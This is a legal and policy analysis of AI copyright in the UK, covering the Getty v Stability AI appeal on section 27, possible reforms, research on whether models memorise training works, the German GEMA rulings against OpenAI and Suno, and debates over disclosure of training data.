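The judge separated creating the weights from recording the result, and held that only the recording counts as "making". This distinction is natural for a printed book, since an author works out the words and a printer then puts them on paper. It is less natural for a neural network, because the training program changes the weights at every step and the finished model is the last set of weights. If the Court of Appeal decides that making the weights includes training them, this part of the judge's reasoning will no longer stand. Getty would still have to overcome her view that something cannot be an "infringing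 copy" unless it is itself a copy.

Getty's reading is hard to limit. Suppose a furniture designer abroad uses unlicensed software to design a chair. Running the software copies it into the computer's memory, which would infringe copyright if done in the UK. If "making" covers every step leading to the finished product, the chair is an infringing copy of the software.

Popple and Acton (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, warned more generally that, on Getty's reading, there could be secondary infringement whenever an article is produced with the benefit of an infringing work at any point in the process. The Court of Appeal could avoid this by counting only copying that directly shapes the article. That test would probably include the weights and exclude the chair, but section 27 contains no such limit, so the court would have to interpret the word "making" as implying one.

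Stability offered several comparisons of this kind, which Getty disputed, and the High Court judge set them all aside as unhelpful (para 561). They still show a drawback of each reading. The High Court's reading lets a developer copy works abroad and sell the resulting model in the UK, while Getty's could make many ordinary products unlawful unless the courts create a limit.

### Permission to appeal

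*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short High Court ruling of 16 December, dealt with what each side could appeal. A judge can give permission to appeal if the appeal has a real prospect of success or if there is another compelling reason to hear it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that Getty's appeal on secondary infringement met both tests.

The judge called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived" in her November judgment. Six weeks later, she gave permission to appeal on all of Getty's grounds, although she did not necessarily accept that every one of them had a real prospect of success. She said the appeal raised a question of statutory construction "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". No court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model.

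The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Two of its three main grounds challenged her conclusions about watermarks appearing in the UK. These were findings of fact she had made after reviewing the evidence in detail, and she saw no prospect of a higher court overturning them.

Stability's remaining ground concerned the average consumer, the notional person whose reactions matter in trade mark law. Stability argued that a watermark's two purposes are to make a picture unusable and to identify who can license it, and that someone who throws away a watermarked picture is not looking at the watermark as a consumer. The judge replied that nobody had given evidence to support this, and that a consumer could respond to both purposes at once. Stability also thought it illogical to read the watermark as a sign of the picture's commercial origin, but the judge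 thought this assumed the consumer was too sophisticated.

After her refusal, Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly. Popple and Acton noted that this carried some risk, because Getty had a contingent appeal ready on its failed claim that the watermarks had damaged its reputation.

The two sides also disagreed about how the court's order should describe the claims Getty had abandoned. Getty wanted them recorded as "discontinued". According to the law firm CMS, Getty feared that if the order said "dismissed", Stability might rely on it in the US litigation under res judicata, which stops a party from bringing a claim that a court has already decided. Stability replied that Getty had pursued the claims through an expensive trial and given them up because they had no merit.

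The judge chose the word "dismissed", but required the order to state that the claims were "fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned", so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them. This wording protects Getty's position in the United States and makes clear to other rights holders that no English court has found unlicensed training lawful. A photographer who can prove that a developer copied their pictures in the UK can still sue.

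The judge ordered Getty to pay 69.4% of Stability's costs, including almost £4.4 million on account. Getty reportedly spent around £7 million on the claim, according to Slaughter and May. Stability faces an inquiry into the damages it owes for trade mark infringement.

### The appeal

The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026, and no judgment appears to have come out by early December. In January 2026, Popple and Acton estimated that the court would need one or two months after the hearing, which would put the decision in December 2026 or January 2027.

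Popple and Acton listed eight errors that Getty says the judge made. In several, Getty says that she ignored the plain words of section 27 and added a requirement that Parliament did not include. Others concern the word "making". Getty says that she considered the finished model but not its development, and never properly explained why training was not part of making the weights. Getty also argues that she misapplied *Sony v Ball* and the pensions case she used to interpret "infringing copy", and that she gave no weight to the purpose of the import rules.

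The BPI, which represents British record companies, intervened in the appeal. Section 27 applies to sound recordings as well as photographs, so a ruling for Getty would help record companies act against music generators trained abroad.

Stability argued that any extension of liability to such models is a matter for Parliament. This kind of argument has good authority behind it. In her November judgment, the judge quoted Lord Wilberforce, who said that courts may apply an old statute to new facts of the same kind but "cannot fill gaps" by asking what Parliament would have done. She relied on that approach when she held that an "article" could be intangible, reasoning that storing a copy in the cloud is much like storing it on a disk.

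Getty can reply that if the words of section 27 already cover the weights, the court is applying the statute, not filling a gap in it. Stability's argument is therefore most useful against Getty's policy argument that developers should not be able to avoid UK law by copying abroad. The policy argument can help Getty only if section 27 can be read the way Getty proposes.

A respondent can also defend a judgment for reasons that the judge rejected. Popple and Acton thought it likely that Stability would ask the Court of Appeal to hold that an "article" must be a physical object. They thought it quite possible that the court would agree, particularly if it was willing to consult Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

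The judge had refused to look at Hansard. Courts consult it only when a statute is ambiguous, obscure or leads to absurdity, and the statement in Parliament must itself be clear. She found no ambiguity, and was also inclined to think that the passages Stability relied on were not clear enough, since they seemed to concern broadcasts and cable programmes (para 591).

Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, doubted that the case had ever depended on a pure question of law, because the judge reached her conclusion after complex technical findings and important concessions by Getty. That is right about the trial, but the Court of Appeal can still interpret section 27 on the agreed assumption that the weights contain none of Getty's works. Its ruling will therefore not establish whether a particular model contains copies. Slaughter and May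 saw no sign that Getty was arguing, as a fallback, that Stable Diffusion does contain its works, and thought that Getty probably could not argue this after its approach at trial.

### What would follow from each result

If the Court of Appeal agrees with the High Court, developers can keep training models abroad and supplying them to UK users, provided the weights have never contained a copy of a protected work. Gringras and Righini (2025), in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, concluded that developers who train outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it". That is fair for models like the one the judge considered, but rights holders could still bring claims over memorised works and infringing outputs. Getty could seek permission to appeal to the Supreme Court. Otherwise, rights holders who object to foreign training itself would have to persuade Parliament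 to change the law.

**If Stability wins because an article must be physical**, the effect would be wider. Sections 22 and 23 would no longer apply to anything that people only download, including an ordinary pirated e-book. Rights holders would keep some protection, because a person who downloads an e-book, or a model that contained a photograph, in the UK also makes a copy there, which can be primary infringement. But a business that received such a model and merely possessed or distributed it might be harder to hold liable. Popple and Acton suspected that Parliament meant primary infringement to deal with intangible copies, and that the Court of Appeal might be drawn to this reading.

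If Getty wins on the meaning of "infringing copy", the court must still decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed copyright. It would have to treat the downloads, the stored dataset and the temporary copies as if they had all been made in the UK, and might have to consider whether any exception covered them. Slaughter and May observed that the court's answer could indicate how it would treat a claim about training that did take place in the UK. Getty could therefore get indirect guidance on the question it abandoned at trial.

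The judge made some of the findings that a higher court would need if it disagreed with her about the law. She found that UK users had downloaded the later models in large numbers and that Stability had the necessary knowledge.

Ownership would be harder to prove. Getty had to show that it owned the copyright in each disputed photograph in the sample, and it failed for two pictures of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground in Brisbane. It said the photographer had worked for a particular Australian company in the Getty group. Its personnel records showed continuous employment there from 1998, but the company did not exist until 2006 (paras 626–635). If a business of Getty's size cannot establish who employed a photographer, claims over millions of pictures could take years to resolve.

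CMS expected that a win for Getty could lead to damages, and possibly to an injunction against distributing such a model in the UK. An injunction would have little effect on the versions that infringed Getty's trade marks, because Stability has already retired them. It would matter much more for a current model.

Businesses other than developers would also be affected, because section 23 covers those that knowingly possess infringing copies. Fairhurst thought that a ruling for Getty could prevent businesses from possessing, selling, hiring, advertising or distributing unlicensed language models in the UK, unless UK law provided a lawful excuse for the training. A British start-up that had downloaded an American model could be at risk once a rights holder told it in writing how the model was trained. But section 22 does not cover imports for private and domestic use, so somebody who downloads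 a model at home to make birthday cards would not infringe by importing it.

Even if Getty won completely, the ruling would probably not cover models hosted abroad, and Popple and Acton presumed that Stability could use this to avoid it. This is an odd result for a policy about unlicensed training, because developers who release their weights may have copied exactly the same works as those who only sell access to their models.

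### Changing the import rules

Nick Eziefula of Simkins told Complete Music Update that laws from an era of physical piracy "cannot easily be stretched" to models that store no copies. That only partly matches the ruling, since the judge did stretch the word "article" to cover files. His broader point, that the creative industries are now looking to lawmakers for an answer, applies whichever way the appeal goes, because the import rules deal with objects crossing a border and much of the AI industry sells remote access.

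Parliament could amend section 27 so that a model counts as an infringing copy if its developer trained it on copies that would have infringed UK copyright had the developer made them in the UK. This would give rights holders what Getty asked the courts for, and Parliament could limit the rule to AI models so that it would not also cover objects such as the chair. It could also make the developer liable and protect businesses that only use the model.

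To be effective, the amendment would have to cover online services as well as downloads. It would then no longer be an import rule in the usual sense, because with an online service only the model's answers enter the UK. Parliament would be making it unlawful to offer people in the UK the use of a model trained without permission.

Rights holders would have to enforce such a rule themselves. Each claimant would need to prove that it owned a work and that the developer had trained on it. Large companies could sometimes do this, but an illustrator with a few hundred drawings online would find it much harder.

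### A condition of market access

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, states that a company must meet the copyright duty wherever the training took place.

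The EU's approach avoids two weaknesses of an import rule. The duties apply when a company offers its model in the EU, whether customers download the weights or use the model through an online service. The European Commission enforces them, so an illustrator does not have to bring a case.

However, the AI Act does not by itself give the illustrator any money. It requires developers to have a copyright policy but not to prove that every copy was lawful, and the Commission's fines do not go to creators. The statement about training abroad is in a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but cannot create a duty on its own. A developer could argue that copying in Virginia never falls under EU copyright law, so a policy for complying with that law need not cover it.

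The same condition would also be much stricter in the UK. EU law lets developers mine works for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out, so developers can comply by leaving out opted-out works. UK law has no such exception, so if Parliament required every model on the UK market to meet UK standards, as the Creative Rights in AI Coalition wants, developers would generally need a licence for each protected work in their training data. The UK could therefore adopt the EU's method and end up with a rule that few existing models satisfy.

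A weaker version might require developers to disclose their sources and respect machine-readable opt-outs as a condition of selling in the UK. Most large developers could probably comply. But rights holders have spent two years opposing an opt-out for training in the UK and are unlikely to welcome one for training abroad.

### Licences or withdrawal

The case for either reform is that it would strengthen rights holders' bargaining position. A developer that had trained its model abroad would have a reason to negotiate if it needed licences to keep its UK customers.

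How much developers would pay for licences depends on what the UK market is worth to them. A company that expects to make £50 million a year from UK customers might pay £20 million a year for licences, but it would not pay £80 million unless it had another reason to be in the UK. The threat of losing one medium-sized market therefore cannot force a developer to pay for its worldwide use of works from every country.

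The licences would also have to cover far more than British works. The UK protects foreign authors too under international copyright treaties, which is how Getty, an American company, could sue in London over pictures by photographers in the United States and Australia. A developer would therefore need permission from rights holders around the world to serve the UK, and British creators would receive only part of what it paid.

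Some owners would refuse and others would be impossible to find. A developer cannot simply remove their works from an existing model, so it would have to train a replacement, risk being sued or leave the market.

Withdrawal from the UK market is a realistic possibility, though it need not be permanent. Meta postponed the launch of its AI assistant in the EU in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator intervened, then introduced a limited version there the following year. That dispute concerned personal data, and Meta could adapt its product fairly quickly, whereas licensing billions of works would take much longer.

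British businesses would suffer much of the harm from a withdrawal. Companies like Guy Gadney's already tend to get new models slightly later than their foreign competitors. A delay of several months would be more serious, particularly for start-ups that build their products on another company's model.

Parliament could reduce the risk by applying a new rule only to models released after a certain date, or by replacing the right to refuse with a right to payment. Applying the rule only to new models would give developers time to prepare, but would leave rights holders with nothing for past training. A payment scheme would let a developer stay in the UK even if some owners could not be found, but would take away the control that many creators want most.

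Requiring developers to disclose what they copied as a condition of access to the UK market looks easier to justify than a full licensing requirement. The duty would apply equally to domestic and foreign developers and would cover hosted models. Complying would also cost so little that few companies would leave the market over it. But disclosure would not answer the rights holders' main objection, because a developer could disclose everything it had copied without paying for any of it.

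### The government's decision to wait

In March 2026 the government decided to keep monitoring how the law treats models trained abroad rather than propose a change, which leaves the High Court's interpretation in place for now.

The government's general reasons for caution, such as weak economic evidence and changing laws abroad, are relevant here too. Getty's pending appeal was also a practical reason to wait, because Parliament might have spent months amending section 27 only for the Court of Appeal to hold that it already covered imported weights. That reason will no longer apply once the court gives judgment, unless the case goes to the Supreme Court.

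The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Music, an informal group of MPs and peers, has called for the law on models trained abroad to change. Its position is close to that of the record companies and the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. All-party groups have no official power, but their members can propose amendments to bills, as Baroness Kidron, acting as an individual peer, did with the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

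If Getty loses, campaigners will continue to push for legislation and can cite the case as a clear example of what the present law does not cover. If Getty wins, technology companies will have the stronger reason to seek a change in the law. They could ask ministers to reverse the ruling or to protect businesses that use models in good faith, and rights holders would then defend the existing law.

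## Whether AI models contain the works they were trained on

Even if Getty loses its appeal, another claimant could win a copyright claim over a model trained abroad, because weights that contain a copy of a work would meet the High Court's test for an infringing copy. *Getty v Stability AI* (2026), by the intellectual property firm Carpmaels & Ransford, explains that the Court of Appeal will not address whether Stable Diffusion stored Getty's photographs, because Getty never alleged that it did.

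A later claimant would have to show that a model retains a particular work and persuade the court that the model's weights can be a copy of it. Researchers have strong evidence that some models retain some works, and a court in Munich has ruled twice since November 2025 that such models contain copies.

### How a model memorises a work

A picture that appears many times in a dataset can influence a model's weights far more than one that appears once. If a dataset contains one copy of a holiday photograph and 500 copies of a film poster, training adjusts the weights towards the poster 500 times as often. Going through the whole dataset too many times can have a similar effect.

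According to the technical primer agreed for the Getty trial, the main cause of memorisation is probably repetition combined with unusual content (para 558). A network can represent an ordinary beach scene using patterns common to thousands of other beach scenes. If a picture resembles nothing else in the dataset, shared patterns are little help, and the network can reduce its error only by learning that picture individually. A network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some for particular images.

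Removing duplicates reduces memorisation because it takes away the extra corrections that repeated copies cause during training, but it is not a complete remedy. A filter that looks for identical files may miss a cropped photograph, or song lyrics that appear on many websites with small differences.

Researchers cannot read a work directly from a model's weights, so they usually test for memorisation by having the model generate output and comparing it with the original. The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which concerns the weights, from extraction, which concerns the output. A model cannot reproduce a long passage from memory unless its weights retain the passage in some form. But the weights may also retain passages that nobody has extracted, so these tests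 can miss some memorised material.

The match has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. For text, the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. If a model had an even chance of correctly predicting each next word of a novel it wasn't trained on, it would get five words in a row right about once in 32 attempts, but 37 in a row only about once in 137 billion.

A model's output is evidence of memorisation only if the prompt did not supply the text. If a user types in the first line of a *Harry Potter* book and a chatbot repeats it, that does not show that the model memorised anything.

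### What researchers have recovered

The best-known early evidence on image models came from Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and used a statistical test to flag those that probably came from the training data. They recovered more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images, including company logos and photographs of identifiable people. When prompted with only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a close copy of a photograph of her from its training set.

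A hundred pictures is a tiny fraction of the billions in the training data, although the search would not have found every memorised image. Carlini and colleagues also trained hundreds of small models to study what affects memorisation, including removing duplicates. Diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, leaked more than twice as much training data as an older type of image generator.

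The largest results since then concern books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 language models with public weights, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could reproduce almost all of the book's more than 300 pages nearly word for word. The procedure had no random element, so the result did not depend on chance.

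These results contradict any general claim that language models do or do not store their training data, because the answer varies by model and by book. Cooper adds that some leading commercial models have memorised an enormous amount of copyright material in absolute terms, though not as a share of their training data.

Some published figures are less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested 81 books on adapted versions of three leading models and reported that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who has helped develop other ways of measuring memorisation, accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, were genuine. But the headline percentage counted any run of five matching words. The researchers also gave each model a detailed plot summary and generated 100 attempts at every excerpt. With that many attempts, some short matches are likely even if the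 model has never encountered the book. Cooper published the criticism after people involved in current or planned copyright cases said they wanted to cite the study.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) decided the case on 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty ruling. The official text is *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

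OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were or how its chorus went. It answered without searching the web. It changed some words, but the lyrics were clearly recognisable (paras 27–29 and 172).

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show how a user could do this, it set the chatbot 13 small puzzles whose answers combined to form lines from two of the songs. The court thought the example helped GEMA, because it showed how much steering a user needed to obtain lyrics that way, whereas GEMA had simply asked for them. The court also ruled out the possibility that the chatbot had produced the lyrics by chance, given their length and complexity (paras 173–175).

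Another way to check for memorisation was to look at the probability a language model gives each possible next token. A model that has memorised a text gives an unusually high probability to the token that comes next in it. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the probabilities for memorised content were often close to 100%.

German courts treat a work as reproduced if somebody has fixed it in a physical form that lets people perceive it, directly or with a device. LG München I held that the models' parameters met this test. It compared them to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy of a song even though it discards much of the recording, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information around the file. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify a distinct set of data within the model for each song, but the court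 held it was enough that the model could generate word sequences that recognisably reproduced the lyrics (paras 183–185).

The court accepted that the German exception for text and data mining can cover copies made to assemble a training dataset, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose its related income and pay damages. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending.

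### GEMA v Suno

On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, an American company that makes a music generator. This case concerned the music of five songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Forever Young", and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had used all six in training.

The prompts gave the model more help than those in the OpenAI case. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, title and style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), they entered the same prompt between four times, for "Mambo No. 5", and 176 times, for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Each prompt produces two recordings, so GEMA could have had up to 352 versions of "Atemlos". It selected the clearest example of infringement for each song and argued that the others infringed too (paras 24–27 and 35).

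A match is less impressive when it is the best of several hundred attempts, and the lyrics may have narrowed the possibilities. GEMA answered that lyrics determine only which syllables a singer stresses. This argument is good if the output follows the original melody and harmony for a long stretch, because words alone leave a composer a huge number of choices. It is weaker for a short or simple phrase. The judges made their own musicological comparison, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

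The court held that Suno's model contained copies of the music. Suno had trained the model in the United States and ran its website there, but the copies were also in Germany because the model was stored on "edge servers", computers placed close to users so that a service responds quickly (paras 25 and 239).

The court also found Suno liable for the copies it made during training. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains that the judges applied US law to those copies and decided the training was not fair use. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls this the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. But Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* says that only collecting societies can use the rule that let GEMA sue in Germany over acts in the United States. The judgment is not yet final, according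 to the law firm CMS.

### Whether the German and English rulings conflict

The results look contradictory, but the courts had different facts before them.

| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Pictures | Text | Music |
| Did the claimant say the model stored its works? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of memorisation | None for any Getty work | Recognisable lyrics in answer to simple questions | Recognisable music from prompts with lyrics, title and style |
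| Where the claimant said the infringing copy was | Weights downloaded in the UK | Models on servers in Germany | Model on edge servers in Germany |
| Did the court find a copy in the model? | No | Yes | Yes |

The High Court found no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's works (para 559), but it did not reject the idea that a model can memorise a work.

The two courts also shared some reasoning. Both thought that copyright law should cover new ways of storing a work, and neither required a copy to be a physical object. Both cited *Austro-Mechana*, the European ruling on cloud storage.

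There is still some tension between the judgments. The High Court found that Stable Diffusion's weights were not a copy partly because they were the product of learned patterns, whereas under the Munich court's approach, a pattern detailed enough to regenerate a song is a copy of it. An English judge could take the Munich court's view without contradicting the Getty decision, because the judge in Getty had no memorised work to consider. But the German rulings do not bind English courts, and a higher court may still overturn them.

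The EU's Court of Justice may also settle part of the question for Germany. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, noted that related questions were pending before that court in case C-250/25. English courts may consider the EU court's answer but do not have to follow it.

### Whether weights can be a copy in law

The main argument for treating weights as a copy is that copyright law has never depended on how a work is encoded. An MP3 file contains only numbers, but it is a copy of a song because a suitable device can recover the song from it. If a model produces 300 pages of *Harry Potter* from a few opening words, the text must have come from the weights, because the prompt is too short to contain it.

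German scholars disagree about whether AI models contain the works they were trained on, according to Förster (2026), a law professor who reviewed their reactions to the OpenAI ruling. Hofmann found the decision convincing at its core, but Peukert objected that a model is not a copy in the technical sense because its parameters do not represent any particular work.

Peukert is right that a model differs from an MP3 file. Each section of an MP3 file belongs to one recording, whereas a language model uses the same weights to write recipes, emails and song lyrics. Researchers have not settled whether a memorised picture has a specific location in the weights. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) cites one paper that tries to locate the neurons responsible for memorisation and another that concludes that memorisation in diffusion models is "not local".

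A file can contain a work even if no separate part of the file holds it. For example, an encrypted archive may mix the data of many books so thoroughly that nobody can point to any one of them, yet anyone with the password can recover them all.

It is hard to decide how much a user can contribute before the work no longer comes from the model. Given detailed enough instructions, a model can produce almost any text, just as a typist can. OpenAI's 13 puzzles were close to that extreme, while in the *Harry Potter* experiment the user contributed very little. In the lyrics case, the words fairly clearly came from the model, because a song's title reveals almost none of them. Suno is harder because the prompts supplied complete lyrics, but not the music that GEMA was suing over.

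The developers' comparison with human learning is weak here. A pianist who knows "Daddy Cool" by heart is not an infringing copy of it, but anyone who downloads a model that contains the song receives the song, even if they never ask for it.

Courts may be more concerned that one memorised song could make an entire model unlawful to distribute, even if the model's other uses had nothing to do with the song. That is not a good reason to say that the model contains no copy, but it is a reason to be careful about remedies, perhaps by awarding damages instead of an injunction where the memorised material is a very small part of the model.

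### What a UK claimant would have to prove

A UK claimant would first need a work it owns and evidence that the developer trained on it. In Munich, OpenAI and Suno did not dispute that they had trained on the works at issue, and Stability did not dispute it for some of Getty's works. If a developer does dispute it, a long, exact match between the model's output and the work may be good evidence of both training and memorisation.

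The claimant would then need an experiment that could survive cross-examination. The prompts should be simple and contain none of the text or image at issue, and the model should not be able to search the web. The claimant should record every attempt, including failures, and run the same test on similar works that the model cannot have encountered, such as books published after training ended. If the model's outputs seem to match those works too, the test is picking up coincidences. Cooper criticised *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for leaving out such controls.

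For written works, the claimant has to meet a scientific standard for showing that the model memorised a passage and a legal standard for showing that the passage is a substantial part of the work. A passage much shorter than 37 words might be a substantial part of a poem, but a match that short would not prove memorisation.

Photographs have no equivalent of the 37-word minimum. Two photographers side by side at a football match may take almost the same picture, so a general resemblance would prove little. Accidental details reproduced in the output, such as the positions of individual spectators or the folds in a player's shirt, would be better evidence for the claimant.

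The experiment also has to use the model in dispute, because memorisation varies between models. Finding a picture in one version of Stable Diffusion would not prove that a later version, trained on different data, contains it.

The claimant would next have to connect the copy to the UK. Downloading the model in the UK would do this, and storing it on a UK server might too. The High Court held that offering software from foreign servers cannot be secondary infringement, but a company whose website is hosted abroad may still store its model locally, as Suno did in Germany. If a developer keeps a model that contains a photograph on a server in London, that could be primary infringement, and the claimant would not have to prove that the developer knew about the copy.

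If a claimant alleges secondary infringement based on memorisation, knowledge could be harder to establish than it was in the Getty case. The judge found that Stability knew enough to be liable if training on unlicensed copies made the model an infringing copy. But a claimant relying on memorisation would have to answer Stability's defence that it did not know or believe the model reproduced any of its training images (para 605).

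Internal messages could help a claimant prove what the developer knew. In February 2023, a Stability employee wrote in an email that the company's models in development were not releasable because, among other problems, they replicated logos and copyrighted artworks (para 607). A claimant could also send its test results to the developer, after which the developer would find it hard to deny knowledge.

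If the claim succeeded, the developer would have to do more than block prompts, which was how Stability responded to Getty's claim about outputs. If the weights themselves are a copy, filtering the output leaves that copy in place, as GEMA argued against Suno. The developer might have to retrain the model, stop distributing it in the UK or obtain a licence.

Such a claim would cover only works that the claimant could show the model had memorised. A hit song or bestselling novel that appears on thousands of websites is much more likely to qualify than a stock photograph that appears once. For most works in a training set, rights holders would still need to rely on Getty's reading of section 27, bring a claim over copying during training in the UK, or secure a change in the law.

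## Whether rights can be enforced without disclosure of training data

A claim over copying during training depends on which works were copied, where and by whom. The developer usually holds this information, but UK law does not require AI developers to publish any of it. Getty Images said after the ruling that even well-resourced companies struggle to protect their works without such a requirement.

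### What Getty had to prove

Getty started with public evidence of what Stable Diffusion was trained on, which many claimants lack. The model cards (short documents describing each model) for versions 1 and 2 listed LAION's data as the training source. LAION had published its lists of web addresses, so anyone could search them for links to Getty's websites. Stability eventually admitted that one list, LAION-2B-en, included about 12.3 million items from those sites, according to the High Court of Justice (para 749).

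A link in the list does not prove that Stability trained a model on the picture, because developers filter the data before training. Stability's head of data strategy, Cedric Wagrez, joined the company in October 2023 and knew little about the datasets behind earlier models. Stability had to investigate whether it had used particular images (para 81). The judge gave little weight to the analysis by Getty's witness on the number of works, because the witness had only a limited understanding of the steps behind it. The judge made no finding on how many of Getty's works Stability had used, and thought it "plainly impractical" to decide who owned each one (paras 749–751). The trial could go ahead on a small sample because Stability agreed not to dispute that it had used 17 named works.

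For the first versions, it was also unclear whether Stability or the academic researchers in Germany had made the copies, because the researchers used computers that Amazon supplied to Stability (para 32).

Where the training took place was the hardest fact to establish. In 2023 Stability told the court that all its training computers were in two Amazon data centres in the United States, and its chief executive said that no employee had worked on the training from the UK. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the judge saw documents that appeared inconsistent with this, and accepted that Getty could argue only by inference because it had no access to the relevant information. She let the claim continue, partly because she saw "reasonable grounds for believing that disclosure may add to or alter the evidence", as quoted by Pinsent Masons. Disclosure here means the stage of an English lawsuit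 when each side hands over relevant documents.

Eighteen months later, Getty had seen Stability's documents and questioned its witnesses, but still had no evidence of training in the UK. According to the High Court, Getty said in a letter of 20 June 2025 that its decision to drop the claims "reflects the impact of oral evidence".

Getty also depended on how thoroughly Stability had searched its own records. One of Stability's IT specialists accepted in cross-examination that his search for laptops available to the company in the UK was flawed. Stability had planned to call a former employee who had worked on its training infrastructure, but decided not to the day before he was due to testify. Getty suggested that the judge should also hold the absence of Stability's founder and its chief technical officer against the company. She refused, partly because nobody had tried to find out whether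 they were available (paras 81–89).

Getty and Stability had each spent more than £7 million by December 2025, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, told CNBC that "we can't pursue all the infringements that happen in one week" (PetaPixel, *Getty Images ‘Spending Millions’ Fighting Stability AI in Court Over Copyright*, 2025). Better information about training would have saved only part of these costs, because the two sides also fought over trade marks, the meaning of section 27 and the ownership of photographs. But the judge said that Getty had pursued the abandoned claims "at vast expense".

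### What disclosure would not fix

If Stability had published a complete record showing that all the copying took place in the United States, Getty would have saved a great deal of money. But Getty still could not have sued in London over that copying, because UK copyright law does not cover copying done abroad. The record would have been more useful in Getty's American case.

Disclosure would not help with ownership either. A claimant must own the copyright or hold an exclusive licence, and Getty had to show this from its own contracts with contributors. The judge found that seven of the 14 sample agreements, each representing a group of similar agreements, were not exclusive licences (para 758).

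Disclosure would help most where UK law already applies. If a London company copies textbooks onto its own computers to fine-tune a model, the publisher may have a good claim but no way to discover the copying. Disclosure would also help with claims that a model has memorised a work. Rights holders could see which of their works to test, and if the disclosure showed how often each work appeared in the training data, they could start with those the model was most likely to have memorised.

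Rights holders mainly want to know what large American developers have copied, but a UK disclosure duty would expose British firms to more legal risk than developers that train abroad. The duty would put more pressure on foreign developers if rights holders could use the information to support claims in the developers' home courts, or if Parliament also changed the law on imported models.

### Baroness Kidron's amendments

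Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, led the attempt to add a disclosure duty to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The Lords added her copyright amendments, but the government removed them in a Commons committee in March 2025. In May, the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins tried to restore them and lost by 287 votes to 88. Peers then voted by 272 to 125 to put a transparency duty back, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*.

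Kidron told the Lords that the taking of creative work was "an assault on the British economy", affecting a sector worth £120 billion (Computing's *Lords Data Bill amendment challenge to government AI plans*). The government replied that it did not want to legislate "piecemeal" before it finished considering the 2024 consultation.

Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the duty, said developers would have to disclose every individual work they used in pre-training, fine-tuning or retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside material to answer a question. She thought this would limit access to data and defeat the purpose of the Bill, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*.

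Ministers removed the duty again by invoking financial privilege, the Commons' right to the final say on public money (Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*). Peers sent back a new version, amendment 49D. On 22 May the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked MPs to reject it too, although the chair had explained that the Commons could waive its privilege by agreeing to the amendment (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). The Commons' formal reason, printed in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, was only that 49D would involve charges on public funds, and did not address whether creators should be able to find out who had used their work.

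On 2 June Kidron proposed a more modest amendment, 49F, which placed duties on ministers instead of developers. Ministers would have had to give the Commons a statement of their views on the scale of copyright infringement in AI training within three months of publishing their report on copyright and AI. The amendment also provided for a draft bill on transparency (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). The report came out on 18 March 2026, so the statement would have been due by mid-June.

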